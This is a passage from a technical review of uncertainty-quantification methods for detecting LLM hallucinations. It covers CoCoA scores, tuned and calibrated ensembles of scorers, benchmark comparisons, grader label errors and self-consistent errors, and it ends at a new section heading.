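CoCoA, which Vashurin and colleagues introduced in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025), combines token probability with agreement. According to *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025), it penalises an answer that the model considers improbable or that differs in meaning from other likely answers. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, use a version that multiplies two confidence scores:

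$$\text{CoCoA}(y) = \text{LNP}(y)\cdot\text{NCS}(y)$$

LNP is the length-normalised probability and NCS is the rescaled cosine similarity. The Olympics answer scores 0.86 × 0.96, or 0.83. If all five resamples had been "It was St. Louis.", the answer would still score 0.73, because the rescaled cosine falls only to 0.85. The token probability therefore influences this product much more than the agreement does.

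The product of two scores between 0 and 1 is never higher than the lower score; for example, two scores of 0.9 give 0.81. So a threshold chosen for either score is too strict for CoCoA's product. The *Systematic Evaluation* avoids this by clipping and normalising the raw values across the dataset, but an answer's score then depends on which other answers are in the dataset.

An advantage of multiplying scores over adding them is that changing the units of one factor doesn't alter the ranking. Vashurin and colleagues compared the two methods on French-to-English translation by Mistral 7B, measuring how much quality rises when the system rejects doubtful outputs (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). When they used the probability of the whole output, the product scored 0.712 and the sum only 0.239. When they used perplexity, which corrects for length, the product scored 0.735 and the sum 0.737. The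 sum probably scored so low with whole-output probability because the log-probability of a long translation is large enough to swamp the agreement term.

### Tuning the weights

Tuning needs graded answers and a quantity to maximise. One common choice is the F1-score, which depends on a threshold. Precision, $P$, is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, $R$, is the share of correct answers that the system accepts. F1 is their harmonic mean:

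$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For answers A to F from the earlier example, a threshold of 0.5 gives a precision of 0.75, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.86. A threshold of 0.75 gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.80.

Bouchard and Chauhan describe two ways to tune an ensemble:

- Choose the weights that give the highest AUROC, then keep them fixed and choose the threshold that gives the highest F1.
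- Choose the weights and the threshold together to give the highest F1.

The first method produces a ranking that remains useful if the operator later moves the threshold. The second may do better at the threshold it was tuned for, but nothing ensures that its weights work well at others. F1 also doesn't directly count wrong answers that the system rejects. A model that is right 93% of the time gets an F1 of 0.96 if the system accepts everything, so tuning for F1 may produce an ensemble that rejects very few answers. An operator who knows how much harm an error does can instead maximise the average score under Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule.

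Neither AUROC nor F1 changes smoothly with the weights. A small adjustment usually leaves the answers in the same order, while a slightly larger one can swap two of them. Gradient-based methods therefore don't work, so Bouchard and Chauhan use Optuna to try many sets of weights. Results on the answers used for tuning look too good, so they divide the graded answers into five parts, tune on four and test on the fifth, and repeat this for each part.

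### Same range, different spacing

Even when scores share a range, their spacing can decide which answer has the higher average, as the earlier square-root example showed. Suppose a judge and a rescaled cosine score two answers, and graded data show how often answers with each score are correct:

| | Judge, raw | Cosine, raw | Raw mean | Judge, calibrated | Cosine, calibrated | Calibrated mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
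| Answer A | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.475 |
| Answer B | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.745 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Answer A ranks higher on the raw scores, but answer B ranks higher on the calibrated ones. The judge's raw scores differ by 0.5 and the cosines by only 0.09, so the judge's scores determine which answer has the higher raw average. But the difference in cosine corresponds to 45 percentage points of accuracy, while the difference in the judge's scores corresponds to only 20.

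Tuned weights can partly compensate for differences in how widely the scorers' values are spread. Answer B scores higher than answer A once the judge's weight falls below about 0.15. At 0.1, for example, B scores 0.94 and A scores 0.91. A scorer with a low weight may therefore still be informative but have widely spread values.

A weight stretches or shrinks a scorer's whole scale by the same factor, so it can't correct uneven spacing. If accuracy rises steeply between cosines of 0.95 and 0.99 but hardly at all between 0.80 and 0.95, no single weight suits both intervals. A weight also can't move a judge's "I am not sure" closer to "Incorrect". Calibrating each scorer first solves both problems, but it requires more graded answers. Good weights also don't make the combined score a probability. The two scores of 0.94 and 0.91, for example, are high mainly because cosines are high.

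### Averages of calibrated scores

Even if every scorer is calibrated, the average of their scores generally isn't. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated if at least two have positive weights. The average also lacks sharpness, so its values stay too close to the middle.

Suppose half of all answers are correct and two judges each give the right verdict 80% of the time, whether the answer is correct or wrong. Calibration turns each judge's "Correct" into 0.8 and "Incorrect" into 0.2. If the judges make their errors independently and both reply "Correct", the average is 0.8, but the probability that the answer is correct is

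$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.2^2} = 0.94$$

The second verdict is additional evidence, and averaging ignores the fact that two independent pieces of evidence are stronger than one.

The general result follows from a short calculation. Let $p$ and $q$ be calibrated scores, $o$ the outcome and $\bar{p} = wp + (1-w)q$ their average. For any calibrated score, the covariance with the outcome equals the score's own variance. Therefore

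$$\text{Cov}(\bar{p}, o) = w\,\text{Var}(p) + (1-w)\,\text{Var}(q) = \text{Var}(\bar{p}) + w(1-w)\,\text{Var}(p-q)$$

If $\bar{p}$ were also calibrated, the last term would be zero. When both weights are positive, this happens only if the two scores are always equal. Otherwise the term is positive, and accuracy rises faster than the average score.

The average needs its own calibrator. Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is the beta-transformed linear pool:

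$$\hat{p} = B_{\alpha,\beta}\!\left(\sum_k w_k\,p_k\right)$$

where $B_{\alpha,\beta}$ is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, an increasing curve from 0 to 1. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), maximum likelihood can estimate the weights and the curve together, and the method also works when the original forecasts are uncalibrated. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the average stays as it is. With $\alpha = \beta = 3$, the curve leaves 0.5 unchanged and turns 0.8 into 0.94, which is the correction the two judges need. Platt scaling or isotonic regression can do the same job.

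The right correction depends on how strongly the judges' errors are related. If the second judge always repeated the first, an average score of 0.8 would mean an 80% chance that the answer is correct. The scores are the same whether or not the second judge repeats the first, so graded answers are needed to measure how often answers that both judges accept are correct.

### Supervised ensembles on nine datasets

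In August 2026, Chauhan and colleagues published the most extensive test of tuned ensembles. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and drew ten resamples per prompt.

| Task | Datasets | Graded items per model |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | OpenR1-Math, BigMath | 1,000 answers each |
| Factual questions | HotpotQA, SimpleQA | 1,000 answers each |
| Reading comprehension | DROP | 1,000 answers |
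| Python programming | Two parts of LiveCodeBench | 442 and 610 programs |
| Paragraphs about rivers and mushrooms | Two sets built from Wikipedia | About 16,000 and 2,700 claims |

For the paragraphs, each score applies to a single claim, not the whole answer. Test cases determined whether the programs were correct, and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded everything else against reference answers or Wikipedia articles. On 400 of the short answers, its grades agreed with those of two people 98.8% and 96.2% of the time, and the two people agreed with each other 97.5% of the time. It showed no sign of favouring its own answers.

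The researchers split each dataset at random 25 times, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. They compared four combiners:

- The weighted average, with weights chosen for AUROC in 1,000 search trials.
- Logistic regression, which extends Platt scaling to several scores.
- A random forest, which averages many decision trees. Each tree sorts answers with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a score exceeds 0.7.
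- Gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

The best ensemble had a higher AUROC than the best single scorer in 30 of 32 settings, counting all four models and pooling the two programming sets. On the 20 short-answer settings, the average gain was 0.03. The largest gain was for Gemini 2.5 Pro on OpenR1-Math, where AUROC rose from 0.832 to 0.898. The gains in programming were only 0.01 to 0.02.

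Chauhan and colleagues note that they chose the best single scorer by its test results, which an operator could not do in advance. But they also report the best of four combiners in each setting, which favours the ensembles in the same way. Judging by their published tables, logistic regression alone beat the best single scorer in 25 settings, tied in five and lost in two. This comparison is a fairer guide for an operator who must pick one combiner beforehand, and it still supports using an ensemble.

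CoCoA was the best single score in three of the short-answer settings, so the paper's statement that it is never the top-performing scorer is true only if the ensembles count as scorers.

### How many graded answers an ensemble needs

Ensembles showed gains with as few as 100 graded answers. The weighted average usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 answers. Logistic regression usually stopped after 200 to 300, though on some datasets it kept improving up to 500. The tree-based methods needed 300 to 500.

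The number of answers in the rarer class probably matters more than the total. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 94% of BigMath right, so 100 graded answers would contain about six wrong ones, too few to estimate weights for 19 scorers. Even with 700 training answers, BigMath was one of the two settings where the logistic regression for this model did worse than a single scorer.

Chauhan and colleagues say an ensemble adds negligible cost, because an operator needs graded answers anyway to find the best single scorer. This is reasonable for labelling but not for running the system. For every question, the full ensemble needs ten resamples, the model's assessments of its own answer, and up to 55 comparisons between answers. If the best single scorer is a token probability, it needs no further calls.

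### Linear and non-linear combiners

Logistic regression calculates

$$\hat{p}(y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k\,\hat{s}_k(y))}}$$

It ranks answers by a weighted sum, as the weighted average does, but its coefficients can be negative and needn't sum to 1. The constant $\beta_0$ and the overall size of the coefficients let it fit the accuracy as well as the ranking. It therefore combines and calibrates in one step. Averages over the 32 settings, calculated from the published tables, show what difference this makes:

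| Combiner | Average AUROC | Average ECE | Highest ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.784 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 0.788 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Random forest | 0.794 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.781 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

The four combiners rank answers about equally well, but the weighted average is much worse calibrated. On SimpleQA, the weighted average and logistic regression had the same AUROC to two decimal places for every model, but the weighted average had an ECE of 0.31 to 0.42, compared with 0.03 to 0.08 for logistic regression. Fitting Platt scaling to the weighted average would probably remove most of the difference in ECE.

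The best ensemble had the lowest ECE in 29 of 32 settings, but the ensembles were trained on graded answers and the single scorers had no calibrator. The comparison therefore shows that calibration helps, but not whether combining several scores gives lower ECE than calibrating a single score.

Trees can represent combinations that a weighted sum can't, such as counting agreement only when the judge also accepts the answer. This helped in some settings. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on OpenR1-Math, the random forest reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.85 for logistic regression and 0.80 for the weighted average. But P(True) alone reached 0.86, which the weighted average could have matched by giving P(True) all the weight. The search probably failed to find good weights for so many scorers, which may explain part of the apparent advantage of non-linear methods.

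More flexible methods can also fit chance patterns. On the river claims, gradient boosting got worse with more training data, falling from 0.674 to 0.663 for GPT-4o-mini. Chauhan and colleagues recommend logistic regression as the best compromise. In the 2025 framework, though, Bouchard and Chauhan found that logistic regression did worse than most individual scorers in the ensemble. They give no details that would explain the difference. The later study by Chauhan and colleagues limited the size of the coefficients and chose the strength of that limit by cross-validation, which may have helped.

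### Different data for tuning and testing

To see whether an ensemble works on new data, Chauhan and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on another of the same kind, pairing OpenR1-Math with BigMath, for example. For programming they did this in one direction only, because one of the two datasets was small, which gave 28 settings in total. AUROC fell by at most 0.03 compared with an ensemble trained on questions from the test dataset, and in 13 settings it didn't fall at all. The transferred ensemble beat the best single scorer in 23 settings, tied in two and lost in three.

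These results are about ranking, and calibration is likely to transfer much less well. GPT-4o answered 93% of HotpotQA questions correctly but only 27% of SimpleQA questions. If only the accuracy changes, the Bayes correction described earlier converts a calibrated score of 0.95 on HotpotQA to about a 35% chance of being correct on SimpleQA. An operator who moves an ensemble to a new dataset can probably keep its weights but should recalibrate its output.

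Chauhan and colleagues did not test transfer between models or between kinds of task, such as from mathematics to factual questions. They expect performance could fall considerably more in those cases.

### Correlated scorers

An ensemble gains little from scorers that make the same mistakes. Chauhan and colleagues also trained ensembles with restricted sets of scorers on the five short-answer datasets. The white-box set contained six scorers that use the token probabilities of a single answer. The AUROCs below, again calculated from the published results, are averages over the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

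| Scorers available | Best single scorer | Best ensemble | Settings where the ensemble won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six white-box scores | 0.72 | 0.73 | 11 of 20 |
| Black-box scores | 0.76 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| All scores | 0.79 | 0.82 | 18 of 20 |

The six white-box scores summarise the same list of token probabilities in slightly different ways. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleQA, each had an AUROC of 0.54, and so did the ensemble. The black-box scores all compare the same resamples, but exact matching, NLI and embeddings tend to fail on different kinds of wording.

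The averages only weakly support Chauhan and colleagues' conclusion that black-box ensembles are nearly as effective as full ones. On average, the black-box ensemble scores 0.03 below the full ensemble, a gap as large as the full ensemble's advantage over the best single scorer. On OpenR1-Math with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap was 0.117, probably because the black-box set lacked P(True). However, the results aren't perfectly comparable. On HotpotQA with the same model, the best black-box scorer has a higher AUROC than the best scorer overall, which would be impossible on identical test data.

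Correlation between scorers can also make the tuned weights unstable. If two scorers are almost identical, weights of 0.6 and 0 give nearly the same ensemble as 0.3 and 0.3, so small changes in the graded answers can move weight from one to the other. The predictions may stay stable, but the weights are then little help in judging which scorer matters. In an untuned average, near-duplicates multiply the influence of one kind of evidence. For example, five agreement scores and one judge score with equal weights give agreement five sixths of the total. Without graded answers, a more sensible default is to average the scores within each family first and then average the families.

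## Tests of the three kinds of score on the same answers

Only experiments can show how much weight to give agreement, token probabilities and a judge's score, and the fairest experiments apply all three to the same answers. Bouchard and Chauhan did this for their 2025 framework. Two independent groups have made similar comparisons, one testing how well the scores rank answers and the other testing their calibration.

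### Six benchmarks and two older models

Bouchard and Chauhan tested Gemini 1.0 Pro and a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in the first version of the framework paper, posted in April 2025. Both models are now very old, so these early results are no guide to current models. The researchers used 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks. GSM8K and SVAMP have numerical answers, CSQA and AI2-ARC are multiple-choice, and PopQA and NQ-Open ask for short factual answers in free text. Each model generated an original answer and 15 resampled answers to every question. The results below are for Gemini, the only one of the two with white-box scores.

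One test measured accuracy among only the answers that scored above a threshold. Gemini got 28% of NQ-Open answers right, and keeping only those that scored above 0.6 on the best black-box score raised accuracy to 63%. On SVAMP, the same threshold on a white-box score raised accuracy from 70% to 85%. Filtering by a judge's verdict made almost no difference on four of the six benchmarks. However, accuracy after filtering doesn't show how many answers were discarded, and a threshold of 0.6 is strict for some scorers and lenient for others.

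Black-box and white-box scorers generally did better than judges on all six benchmarks. On SVAMP, the semantic entropy score had an AUROC of 0.88, while the best judge had 0.51, barely above chance. The ranking of scorers within each family varied by benchmark. Minimum token probability, for example, did very well on NQ-Open and poorly on GSM8K.

The published precision and recall, together with Gemini's overall accuracy, are also enough to estimate how many correct and wrong answers each scorer accepted at the threshold chosen to maximize F1. The F1 for accepting every answer depends only on the accuracy.

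| Benchmark | Scorer | F1 | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | Semantic entropy score | 0.89 | 91% | 35% |
| SVAMP | Length-normalised probability | 0.86 | 90% | 49% |
| SVAMP | Best judge | 0.60 | 52% | 50% |
| SVAMP | Ensemble | 0.88 | 94% | 45% |
| SVAMP | Accept everything | 0.82 | 100% | 100% |
| NQ-Open | Semantic entropy score | 0.57 | 64% | 24% |
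| NQ-Open | Minimum token probability | 0.56 | 56% | 17% |
| NQ-Open | Best judge | 0.48 | 79% | 60% |
| NQ-Open | Ensemble | 0.57 | 68% | 22% |
| NQ-Open | Accept everything | 0.44 | 100% | 100% |

On SVAMP, the judge accepted about half of the correct answers and about half of the wrong ones, which is no better than chance. (In the paper's text, this judge is Gemini judging itself, but in its table it is the external judge.) The judge's F1 is far below the 0.82 for accepting every answer, probably partly because of how its verdicts were converted into scores. "Incorrect" becomes exactly 0, while the thresholds appear to lie strictly between 0 and 1, so no threshold could accept an answer with that verdict. If "Incorrect" had scored 0.01, a low enough threshold would have raised the judge's F1 to 0.82 without changing its verdicts or AUROC.

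F1 can also hide differences that matter to an operator. On NQ-Open, semantic entropy and minimum token probability have almost the same F1, but minimum token probability accepts fewer wrong answers. If a correct answer adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts 1, minimum token probability scores about 34 points per 1,000 questions and semantic entropy about 7.

Bouchard and Chauhan write that their ensemble "typically surpasses its individual components", which is true of most components but not of the best one. By F1, the ensemble beat the best single scorer only on GSM8K, by 0.62 to 0.58. It tied on two benchmarks and lost on three.

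The later version has stronger evidence for ensembles. Across four models and six benchmarks, Bouchard and Chauhan found that the ensemble beat the best single scorer in 18 of 24 cases on AUROC and 16 of 24 on F1. These counts don't show how large the gains were, but the average gain of 0.03 in the 2026 ensemble study suggests they may have been small.

### Sixteen scorers on two models

Kang and colleagues compared 16 scorers on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and GSM8K, and on FactScore-Bio, which asks for biographies containing many facts. The answers came from GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. The table gives the AUROCs of seven scorers on the short-answer tasks.

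| Scorer | TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA, GPT-4o-mini | GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eccentricity | 0.809 | 0.817 | 0.703 | 0.754 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.799 | 0.813 | 0.699 | 0.735 |
| MARS | 0.763 | 0.792 | 0.730 | 0.735 |
| P(True) | 0.727 | 0.772 | 0.654 | 0.833 |
| Stated confidence | 0.759 | 0.836 | 0.579 | 0.652 |
| Multi-LLM Collab | 0.632 | 0.778 | 0.689 | 0.933 |
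| LARS | 0.861 | 0.852 | 0.834 | 0.840 |

Eccentricity, described earlier, places answers as points in space according to their similarity. MARS weights token probabilities by how much each token contributes to the answer's meaning. Multi-LLM Collab has other models check the answer. LARS learns from graded answers, which gives it an advantage over the other six.

The ranking of the scorers changes with both the model and the task. Twelve of the 16 have results in every setting. The rank correlation of their AUROCs, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order, is 0.79 between the two models on TriviaQA but only 0.26 on GSM8K. Between the two tasks, it is 0.51 for Llama 3 8B. For GPT-4o-mini it is −0.31, so a scorer's rank on general knowledge was no guide to its rank on mathematics.

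Scorers that prompt a model to assess an answer changed rank the most between TriviaQA and GSM8K. Among the 12 scorers for GPT-4o-mini, stated confidence fell from second place on TriviaQA to last on GSM8K, while P(True) rose from eleventh to third and Multi-LLM Collab from joint ninth to first. The two probably rose because a capable model can check a school mathematics problem by solving it again, but can't recover a missing fact by checking. Llama 3 8B is weaker at mathematics, and its P(True) did worse on GSM8K than on TriviaQA.

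The judges' poor results in the 2025 framework may therefore reflect the choice of Gemini 1.0 Pro and the three verdicts it could give more than a weakness of judges in general. Bouchard and Chauhan themselves expected that newer models or other prompts might do better. In the 2026 ensemble study, P(True) did well for Gemini 2.5 Flash on a set of mathematics problems.

Small gaps in the table mean little, because an AUROC of 0.80 from 1,000 answers, half of them correct, has a standard error of about 0.014. P(True)'s rise from 0.654 to 0.833 between models on GSM8K is far larger than that, but eccentricity's lead over semantic entropy is not.

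All the scorers did about equally badly on the biographies, with AUROCs between 0.635 and 0.717. Stated confidence was the best for both models, although it had been among the worst on mathematics. LARS came second to last for GPT-4o-mini, so its training on graded answers apparently didn't carry over to long texts.

Kang and colleagues also report the prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR. It tracks accuracy among the remaining answers as the system rejects more and more of the doubtful ones, and compares the area under this curve with the areas for random and perfect ordering:

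$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{area}_{\text{scorer}} - \text{area}_{\text{random}}}{\text{area}_{\text{perfect}} - \text{area}_{\text{random}}}$$

A PRR of 0 is no better than random rejection, and 1 is perfect. The most confident answers affect PRR most because they remain at almost every rejection rate, so PRR and AUROC can rank two measures differently. For GPT-4o-mini on TriviaQA, eccentricity has a slightly higher AUROC than semantic entropy (0.817 against 0.813) but a lower PRR (0.632 against 0.673), which suggests that it gave more wrong answers very high confidence scores. AUROC and PRR depend only on the order of the answers, so this comparison tests discrimination, not calibration.

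### Calibration on scientific questions

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) compared the calibration of scores in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. They gave 12 open-weight models 250 questions from each of eight test sets, ranging from arithmetic word problems (SVAMP) to graduate-level science questions (GPQA). They collected ten responses to each prompt, 685,000 in total. The models explained their reasoning, so responses averaged from 286 tokens on SVAMP to 2,403 on GPQA.

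Five of the test sets are multiple-choice. For these, the researchers had the model reason about whether each option was correct, one option at a time. Each confidence score therefore applies to a yes-or-no conclusion about one option rather than a choice among four. The answers in the other three sets are numbers.

Four kinds of score took part:

| Score | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's own estimate of the probability that it is right | A few high values for most answers |
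| P(True) | Probability of "True" when the model checks its response | Mostly near 1 for many models |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Token probabilities, adjusted for alternatives with the same meaning | Near 0 for long responses |
| Answer consistency | Share of the ten responses with the same final answer | Well calibrated across models and test sets |

Stated confidence did somewhat better for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, especially on the hardest questions. Müller and colleagues chart the ECE and AUROC of each score for every pair of model and test set, so the evidence for these results is mainly a pattern visible in the charts rather than average values.

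Claim-conditioned probability failed largely because of how it was converted into a score for whole responses. Its developers designed it for single claims, and Müller and colleagues extended it by multiplying the confidence of every token. If each token scored 0.99, a response of 286 tokens would score 0.06, and one of 2,403 tokens about 0.00000000003. A geometric mean would give 0.99 in both cases, but it would bring back the problem of dilution.

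The benchmark also left out perplexity, the most common white-box score. Müller and colleagues accepted only methods with scores between 0 and 1, which excluded perplexity and the number of semantic sets. But both can easily be converted to that scale. The reciprocal of perplexity is the length-normalised probability, and the number of semantic sets needs only the simple formula given earlier. The benchmark's results therefore support the advice against using token-based scores without further validation more strongly for P(True) and claim-conditioned probability than for white-box scores as a whole.

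The scoring method also favored answer consistency as a measure. Müller and colleagues scored all ten responses to a prompt, not just one original answer. Suppose nine responses conclude that an option is wrong and one concludes that it is right. The nine each score 0.9 and the one scores 0.1. (The published formula leaves the response itself out of the count, but the paper's listed values, from 0.1 to 1.0, include it.) Either the nine are correct and the one is wrong, or the reverse. The accuracy of responses scored 0.1 must therefore equal 1 minus the accuracy of those scored 0.9, and the same goes for 0.2 and 0.8.

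Answers with high scores will thus be more accurate than answers with low scores, as long as majorities are usually right. This affects one of the paper's main measures, the correlation between score and accuracy across bins, which counts nearly empty bins as much as full ones. The correlation can also be perfect when the scores are not calibrated, for instance if scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 correspond to accuracies of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70. Neither objection overturns the main result. Answer consistency also did well on the numerical questions, which don't have this built-in symmetry.

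A separate experiment tested the probabilities of the answer letters A to D on four multiple-choice sets, with up to 20 models. Post-training usually pushed nearly all the probability onto one letter, as in Xie and colleagues' experiments, although Mistral's models were an exception. Among the reasoning models, the gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning, and the probability of the final letter was then close to 1. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several options, and their letter probabilities stayed more spread out and were at least roughly as well calibrated as those of their base models. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in the developers' training explain this contrast, but they had no access to the details.

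Müller and colleagues also argue that no recalibration can help once scores have collapsed in this way, because the scores no longer carry information about correctness. This is true of identical scores, but scores that are only crowded together can still rank answers, as those of Qwen3 4B did on TriviaQA. They report AUROC, which measures this ranking, but chose not to use it as a criterion, so an operator should check the ranking before discarding a crowded score.

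### Errors in the correctness labels

All of these tests rely on correctness labels, and the graders that assign them make mistakes. Kang and colleagues note that measures of text overlap often miss answers with the same meaning but different wording, while a model used as a grader may be biased.

If the grader's mistakes have nothing to do with the score, they pull every AUROC towards 0.5 by the same factor. Let $\alpha$ be the share of answers labelled correct that are really wrong, and $\beta$ the share of answers labelled wrong that are really correct. Then

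$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - \alpha - \beta)\left(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Even a good grader's errors can substantially lower the measured AUROC when the model is usually right. Suppose 940 of 1,000 answers are correct and the grader mislabels 2% of each kind. It labels about 78 answers wrong, of which 19 are really correct, so $\beta$ is 0.24. A true AUROC of 0.80 is then measured as 0.73. The gap between AUROC and 0.5 shrinks by the same factor for every scorer, so their order stays the same.

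If grading mistakes depend on something that also affects a score, they can change how the scores rank against each other. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) examines one such factor, response length. A common overlap measure divides twice the number of shared words by the total number of words in the answer and reference. If the reference is "St. Louis", the answer "St. Louis" gets 1.00. "The 1904 Summer Olympics took place in St. Louis, Missouri" gets only 4/12, or 0.33, so a grader with a cut-off of 0.5 marks this correct answer wrong. Joint token probability also tends to be low for long answers, so its low value looks like a detected error.

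A hypothetical test with 100 answers shows how large the effect can be. In this test, the joint probability depends only on answer length, and short and long answers are equally accurate.

| Answers | Number | Joint probability | Really correct | Marked correct by overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50 | 0.8 | 30 | 30 |
| Long | 50 | 0.2 | 30 | 15 |

The AUROC is 0.50 with the true labels, because the score contains no information about correctness, but 0.65 with the overlap labels. In practice, the size of the effect depends on how much the lengths vary and how strict the grader is. A model grader biased toward long answers would instead make the joint probability look worse than it is.

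Answer length may also help explain why the ranking of the measures in Huang and colleagues' test depended on how much an answer had to overlap with the reference to count as correct. With a strict cut-off, the answers counted as correct are mostly short ones that closely match the reference.

Other scorers can also share a bias with the labels. Suppose the answer key says "624", the original answer is "624 pages." and all five resamples are "624". A grader that requires an exact match marks the original wrong, and the exact match rate scores it 0 because none of the resamples match it exactly. The test then counts the low score as a correctly detected error, even though the answer is right. A judge from the same model family as the grader may also misread the same answers as the grader, although the answer key helps the grader avoid some of these mistakes.

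Questions with a single checkable answer avoid much of this. Müller and colleagues used them for that reason, but they still needed a model to extract the conclusion from each long response. To test this step, they had three models process the same 10,000 responses by Llama 3.3 70B, and all three agreed on 97.74% of them. Agreement doesn't prove that the extractions were correct, particularly as Llama 3.3 70B was one of the three models. Extracting a conclusion is also easier than grading a free-text answer.

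For free text, a researcher can check a sample by hand and compare the grader's error rates for short and long answers. In the invented test, 15 of the 35 long answers marked wrong are correct, so checking 20 of them would find eight or nine grading mistakes, while the same check of short answers would find none. Calculating AUROC separately for short and long answers also removes the false advantage, giving 0.50 within each group.

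Another useful check is to score answers by length alone, ranking shorter ones higher. In the invented test, this gets the same AUROC as the joint probability, 0.65, which suggests that the joint probability may be measuring only length. But long answers are sometimes wrong more often, in which case length is evidence of error, and only the hand-checked labels can show which explanation is right.

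## Answers for which one number misleads

Hand-checked labels make a test fairer, but they add no information to the score being tested. A calibrator's only input is that score, so it gives a wrong answer and a correct one the same probability if their scores are equal.

### Wrong answers that never change

Suppose a model answers 200 questions, every resample repeats its original answer, and all 200 answers have the same token-probability score. Of these answers, 160 are correct and 40 are wrong. A calibrator maps them all to 0.80, the group's accuracy, but it can't lower the scores of the wrong answers without also lowering those of the correct ones. Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer sets the threshold at 0.75, so the system accepts all 200, while a penalty of 9 raises it to 0.9, so the system rejects them all. Combining the agreement and token-probability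 scores doesn't separate the correct answers from the wrong ones, because both scores are the same for every answer.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call such mistakes self-consistent errors and measure how common they are. They took each model's answer at temperature 0, drew 15 more at temperature 0.5, and counted a wrong answer as self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning according to an NLI model. They tested nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Resampling therefore misses a larger share of the errors that larger models make.

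The number of self-consistent errors depends on the sampling temperature. If a model gives a wrong answer 80% of the time at temperature 1, and a single alternative the rest of the time, all 15 resamples would repeat the wrong answer only 3.5% of the time at temperature 1, but about 40% of the time at 0.5. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues call self-consistent would probably have shown up as disagreement at temperature 1.

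They then tested how well several scores separate correct answers from each type of error. The AUROCs below are averages over four models and two datasets, calculated from the published results.

| Score | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe of the model's internal state | 0.91 | 0.81 |

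The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition. A self-consistent error has an entropy of zero, so a correct answer can tie with it but can't have a lower entropy. The AUROC was slightly above 0.5 in two of the eight settings, perhaps because the score used other samples or weighted the clusters. The definition doesn't determine the other scores, so their decline is more informative. P(True) stayed above chance in every setting, which means that a model asked to check its answer sometimes gives a low rating to a claim that it would repeat 15 times. But its AUROC was as low as 0.53 in one setting, so a model often makes the same mistake when it judges its own answer.

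### Evidence from a second model

New evidence can divide a group of answers that a calibrator has to treat alike. Tan and colleagues found that a second model often doesn't share the first one's fixed mistakes. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. Suppose a second model gives the same answer as the first on 10% of the 40 wrong answers above and on 90% of the 160 correct ones:

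| Second model's answer | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first model's | 144 | 4 | 0.97 |
| Different | 16 | 36 | 0.31 |

The single score of 0.80 is replaced by 0.97 and 0.31, so a threshold of 0.9 now keeps most of the correct answers. The example is optimistic. The 90% is an assumption, and the 9.6% excludes questions on which Llama gave the same wrong answer in some samples but not all. A judge that reads the proposed answer may also accept a claim it would never have generated.

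Tan and colleagues gave the second model the question and the first model's answer, then trained a probe on the second model's internal state instead of asking it for a verdict. They took a weighted average of this probe's score and the score from a probe on the first model. This raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86. When they trained the probes on one dataset and tested them on the other, it rose from 0.75 to 0.83.

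They recommend a larger second model from a different family, but size seems to matter more than family. For Qwen2.5 7B's answers on SciQ, the model's own probe reached 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model raised this to 0.836 if it was another Qwen and 0.845 if it was a Llama. Adding the 72-billion-parameter Qwen raised it to 0.869, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama raised it to 0.879. With the large Qwen, the best weight for the original model's probe was zero. The experiment supports using a second model in general, but all of these probes need graded answers and access to the models' internal states, so it doesn't show how well an external judge would do through an interface that returns only text.

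### Questions with several right answers

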